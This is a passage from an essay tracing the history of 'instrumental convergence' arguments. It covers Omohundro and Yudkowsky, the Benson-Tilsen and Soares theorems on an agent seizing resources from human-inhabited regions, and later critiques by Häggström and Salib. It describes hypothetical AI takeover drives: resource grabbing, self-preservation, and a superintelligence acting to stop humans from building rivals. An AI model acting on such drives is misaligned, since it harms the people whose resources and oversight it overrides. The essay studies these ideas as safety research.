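The texts also have similarities that can be explained without borrowing. Omohundro imagined a chess robot that stops playing and increases the number in its record of wins, which is close to the "pleasure counter" in the 2001 document. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both thought the designer could avoid this by giving the AI a goal about the outside world instead of the counter. But Omohundro introduced the example through well-known experiments on rats with wires in their brains, and Yudkowsky through a science-fiction story, so each could have thought of it independently. Omohundro also based his case on economic theory, and anyone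 who asks what a goal-seeking machine would need is likely to think of staying in operation and having enough materials.

The LessWrong Wiki credits Omohundro as the first to explore these drives. The credit is reasonable if it refers to a systematic argument about AIs of any design, but Clemmensen and Yudkowsky had made nearly as general a claim about intelligence and resources at least seven years earlier.

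### Theorems about resources

The early writers argued from examples, as Omohundro and Bostrom mostly did. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to state exactly when an agent will seize resources. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. They traced the idea to Omohundro and Bostrom and mentioned Minsky's Riemann Hypothesis story as an early version of the intuition.

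Their model contains one agent and a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources in each region determine what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds the values, and chooses the plan with the highest total.

Now suppose the agent places no value on what happens in one region, which may be where humans live. Without taking anything from that region, it can reach a total of at most 50. If it builds solar panels there, they will eventually produce more energy than it took to build them, and the extra energy would let it reach 60. The main theorem implies that every best plan includes taking resources from the region, whatever the agent values elsewhere, as long as the extra resources let it do better.

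Another theorem allows the agent to care slightly about the region. If events there can change its total by at most 5, the gain of 10 still ensures that it takes resources. If they can change the total by 15, the theorem no longer guarantees this, and the agent might leave the region alone or change it in some other way.

A toy example shows why an agent that cares about a region may not protect the people in it. The agent acts in a world of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. It can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible. Suppose humans live in a region that reads 0110 and like it that way. If the agent does not value that region and has enough 0s to change elsewhere, it will burn at least three of the four bits for energy. If it values 1s there as well, it might burn the first 0 and use the energy to turn the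 last 0 into a 1, which leaves a burnt bit followed by 111 instead of the pattern the humans wanted.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer people who expected a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because space contains far more energy. In the model, an agent that can use both will take both, unless taking Earth's energy uses more resources than it yields. They thought that exception was unlikely to apply, since an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million more in plants and other living matter.

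They also considered whether forming alliances was a convergent subgoal. Some writers, including Mark Waser, had argued that intelligent systems would become ethical because trade and cooperation help with almost any goal. In the model, the agent cooperates only while cooperation gains it more than force would. Yudkowsky's selfish AI of 2003 follows the same rule, but in the model the rule applies to an agent with any goal.

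The agent in the model plans perfectly, whereas a real AI would have to approximate and might never discover the best plan. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the theorems show much about acquiring resources but little about self-protection or self-improvement. The researchers could represent death only by adding a rule that the agent loses its ability to act if certain regions enter certain states, and they found this unsatisfactory. They also wrote that the mathematics was not difficult and people who already accepted Omohundro's reasoning would find the theorems trivial.

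### Later criticism and defence

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested the later theory in four ways. One was based on moral realism, the view that some things are objectively good or bad. If any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover those moral truths and act on them, its original goal might not matter for long. Yudkowsky had expected something like this in 1998. Bostrom answered that an agent could be extremely good at planning yet lack whatever ability it takes to understand moral truths or be moved by them.

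Another criticism, made in a LessWrong post whose title begins *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, concerns the scope of an AI's goals. The post disputes the argument that useful AIs must be consistent, that consistent AIs maximise utility, and that such maximisers are dangerous. It accepts that an AI may be consistent, but points out that the AI could care only about something narrow, such as the quality of the code it produces. An AI of roughly human ability could be just as useful with such a goal. The author expects this protection to weaken as AIs approach superintelligence, because people will want them to act more widely and it may become harder to train AIs with narrow goals rather than ones that care about the whole world.

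This criticism exposes a gap in the 2001 argument about converting the solar system. If the AI's only goal is a piece of code due this afternoon, the extra matter would arrive too late to help. The early writers noticed goals that an AI can finish, but said much less about goals with a deadline or a narrow subject.

*Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, offers a strong reply, at least for an AI with several goals. An AI can use more resources if it has any preference that it can never completely satisfy. Even if it could finish ninety-nine of a hundred goals, it would still want more resources for the last. The page adds a motive that received little attention in the earlier debates. A superintelligence would want to stop humans from building another one, since a rival might destroy it or take a share of the universe. It could not control when the humans would succeed,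 so it might have to act before it was fully prepared.

The early writers agreed most on the subgoal of self-improvement, which the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) challenges in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that an AI able to improve itself would have good reasons not to, because a more capable version could threaten the original just as a superintelligence could threaten people. He adds that talk of what AIs want can be metaphorical, as long as they act as if they had goals.

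Yudkowsky's condition that an improved AI must still be Friendly would also keep an AI from improving itself if it were too uncertain about its successor's goals. A similar condition applies to an AI with almost any lasting goal, so self-improvement is a convergent subgoal only for AIs that can predict their successors' goals well enough. Salib's objection is therefore strongest if Goertzel was right in 2002 that an AI's goals are likely to drift as it rewrites itself.
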